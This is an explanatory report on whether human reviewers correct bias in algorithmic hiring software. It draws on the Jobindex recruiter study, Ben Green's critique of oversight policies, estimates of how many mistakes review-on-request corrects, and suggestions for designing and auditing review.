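The best evidence that people can reduce a tool's bias comes from recruiters doing their normal jobs. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or skip it, then search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy on average. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

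The table shows a woman's chance of being selected as a proportion of a man's, so 1 would mean equal chances.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Software alone, vacancies where recruiters used the list | 0.71 |
| Recruiters choosing from the list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, searching after they had seen the list | 0.88 |
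| The same recruiters, everyone they contacted | 0.85 |

The last four rows cover the same vacancies, so they are good evidence that the recruiters improved on the software. The recruiters chose a group from the software's list that was fairer than its top picks, and then found a still fairer group by searching. The software alone would have failed the American four-fifths rule, though that rule doesn't apply in Denmark.

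It's less certain that recruiters did better with the software than without it, because they chose when to use the list. They often based that choice on the industry and how difficult they thought the vacancy was, so the vacancies where they used the list may have differed from the others in ways that affected the ratio. The ratio also compares everyone in the database, not just people qualified for each job.

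It is also unclear how recruiters corrected a gender bias when they couldn't see anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny helped. When recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.73 for candidates who appeared on their screens to 0.78 for those they clicked on and 0.85 for those they contacted. The software may also have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos, in which case today's recruiters were partly correcting the habits of earlier ones.

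Kaya and Bogers cite other research with encouraging but mixed results. In a 2019 experiment by Andi Peng and colleagues, people chose from lists of candidates that software had balanced by gender. Balancing the lists reduced bias for some occupations, but not for those where people strongly preferred one sex. A 2024 study by Christopher Harris found that combining human reviewers with bias-correcting software reduced age disparities in who was selected for interviews.

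The Danish recruiters could look beyond the software's list, which gave them an advantage over recruiters who see only the applicants a filter has passed. The research also covers only the process up to the first contact, so it doesn't show whom employers hired.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), policy scholar Ben Green argues more broadly against human oversight. He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. The research available to him suggested that people do this badly, accepting poor advice and overruling good advice.

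If so, Green argues, these policies create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Review on request also leaves it to people who have already been harmed to put things right. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve both before the agency could go ahead.

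Later experiments mostly support his view of what reviewers can do. Wilson and colleagues found that people accepted bad advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that they both accepted bad advice and overruled good advice. Good software may even make reviewers less careful, an effect Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers describe Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

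Green also said in 2025 that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*. He was talking about systems such as Gmail's spam filter, but a recruiter with 10,000 applications has the same problem.

There is also some support for his worry about false security. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI had often helped to define the job's requirements, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise the candidates before they decided anything. A recruiter could therefore overrule every recommendation and still be judging candidates by criteria that AI had helped to write.

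Many of these recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because their bosses expected it or applicants were using it themselves. Surati and colleagues warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, may lose the skills they need to check AI output. The sample is small, and few of the people approached agreed to take part, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

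The Danish results count against the strongest version of Green's argument, that people can't correct a biased tool. They don't undermine his demand for evidence, since Jobindex could measure what its recruiters did from its records. His proposal would need some changes for private employers, because the public doesn't vote on a retailer's hiring software. But the retailer could still test whether its reviewers catch mistakes before relying on their review.

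### The missing evidence on disabled applicants

No experiment appears to have tested whether human review of hiring software helps disabled applicants. Wilson and colleagues varied only race, and all their candidates were men. Gaudeul and colleagues studied gender and nationality, and Kaya and Bogers studied gender.

These results may understate how much review could help the applicant with the 14-month gap. In both experiments, people had no facts about the candidates that could show the AI had missed something. A reviewer who learns that she was having cancer treatment during the gap would have such a fact, and therefore a reason to overrule the filter.

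The results could also be too optimistic. Jobindex's recruiters couldn't see gender, but this applicant may have to reveal her illness to explain the gap, and employers often respond worse to applicants who disclose a disability. A recruiter who cares about balance may also notice if a shortlist contains few women, but is unlikely to notice that it contains nobody who has been seriously ill.

Researchers could test the effect of human review fairly easily by giving recruiters applications that a filter had rejected for an employment gap and randomly varying the explanation. Some applications would give no explanation, some would mention caring for a parent, and some would mention cancer. They could also tell only half the recruiters that they may disregard gaps. Comparing how often each group overruled the filter would show whether recruiters use new facts fairly, and whether they need permission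 to do so.

### How many mistakes does review on request correct?

The European and Colorado rights to human review require the applicant to ask for it. Suppose software rejects 10,000 applicants, including 500 whom a careful recruiter with all the facts would have interviewed. If 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a review and 20% of those 200 reviews succeed, the employer reverses 40 rejections. Review therefore corrects at most 40 of the 500 mistaken rejections, or 8%.

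Even 8% is optimistic, because it assumes that every successful review corrects a mistake. Only 5% of the rejections are wrong, so if the 200 people who ask for a review are a random selection, about 10 of them should have had an interview. A perfect reviewer would then correct only 2% of the mistakes. Telling applicants why the software rejected them should raise that number from 10 towards 40, because people with a good case would be more likely to recognise it.

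The table varies the request rate and allows 20 minutes for each review.

| Rejected applicants who ask | Reviews | Most mistakes corrected if 20% of reviews succeed | Mistakes corrected if requests are random and the reviewer is perfect | Recruiters' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 20 (4%) | 5 (1%) | 33 hours |
| 2% | 200 | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) | 67 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 100 (20%) | 25 (5%) | 167 hours |
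| 10% | 1,000 | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) | 333 hours |
| 25% | 2,500 | 500 (100%) | 125 (25%) | 833 hours |

Disabled applicants could do worse than these figures suggest. If explaining an illness put off reviewers as much as disclosing a disability put off employers in the accounting experiment, 200 disabled applicants would win about 30 reviews instead of 40.

Suppose the six-month rule caused 300 of the 500 mistakes. If the retailer deletes the rule before running the filter, it prevents all 300, including those affecting people who would never have complained. If its other criteria still reject everyone else the rule had caught, recruiters spend about 25 more hours reading applications. Review on request would need at least 1,500 requests and 500 hours to correct 300 mistakes. At a 2% request rate, deleting the rule prevents more mistakes than review corrects if the rule causes more than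 40.

Human review is more useful for mistakes that don't come from a single rule, such as a low score for someone whose unusual career the software can't interpret. The employer could choose which cases to review instead of waiting for requests. For example, Barach's rescoring method selected 5% of decisions for review and found 55% of the people harmed. Choosing cases by group membership alone found only 6%.

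Barach tested the method on other kinds of data, so his tests can't show whether it would find the retailer's mistakes equally well. If it did, 500 reviews of decisions it flagged would find 275 mistakes, whereas 500 reviews on request would correct at most 100. But correcting the flagged decisions still left a disparity between groups, because some of the features Barach treated as legitimate qualifications were linked to protected traits.

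### What should a review include?

Asking reviewers to judge an application before they see the score is a sensible precaution, but the direct evidence comes from outside hiring. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think for themselves, for example by having them answer before they saw the advice, but they liked those designs less.

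The Danish recruiters worked in the opposite order and found their fairest group of candidates after looking at the software's list. But they then searched for themselves, so searching independently may matter more than doing it before seeing the list. An employer with 10,000 applications can't have a person judge them all first. It could hide the scores at first for borderline cases and a random sample, and record how often recruiters change their minds after seeing the scores.

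Reviewers need the authority to change a decision, but the software may not make this easy. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used human-resources data to test eight tools that help non-experts build machine-learning models. Most didn't let users meaningfully override decisions about fairness. Giving reviewers authority without guidance is also risky. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment used their freedom partly to follow their own preferences, and in later interviews some asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The retailer could tell its reviewers to disregard gaps that applicants explain, which is more useful than telling them to use their judgment.

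Giving recruiters more time may make their decisions fairer, but the evidence is only suggestive. At Jobindex, the candidates whom recruiters had examined most closely were the fairest group, but recruiters were not randomly assigned different amounts of time. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their study did not test the effect of more time.

Letting applicants submit new evidence is the feature of human review most likely to help disabled people, although no experiment has tested it. If the filter made a mistake because it lacked a fact, a reviewer who also lacks that fact is unlikely to correct it, however much time and authority she has. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that AI systems let reviewers add relevant information. Applicants need a way to supply that information, preferably before the rejection.

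An employer can't tell whether human review works without tracking how often reviewers overrule the software, though tracking alone doesn't make decisions fairer. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A low override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but the retailer could test her by adding 50 applications that it knows the software wrongly rejected. If she overturns only ten of those rejections, she has missed 80% of the mistakes. Airports test their security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

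The retailer should also compare override rates for men and women, which would reveal the recruiter who overturns rejections for men at twice the rate for women. It can't easily do the same for disabled applicants, because it mostly doesn't know who they are. But it can record why each review succeeded. If the six-month rule causes 300 of the 500 mistakes, about 24 of the 40 successful reviews should involve an employment gap, so the retailer can identify the rule and delete it.
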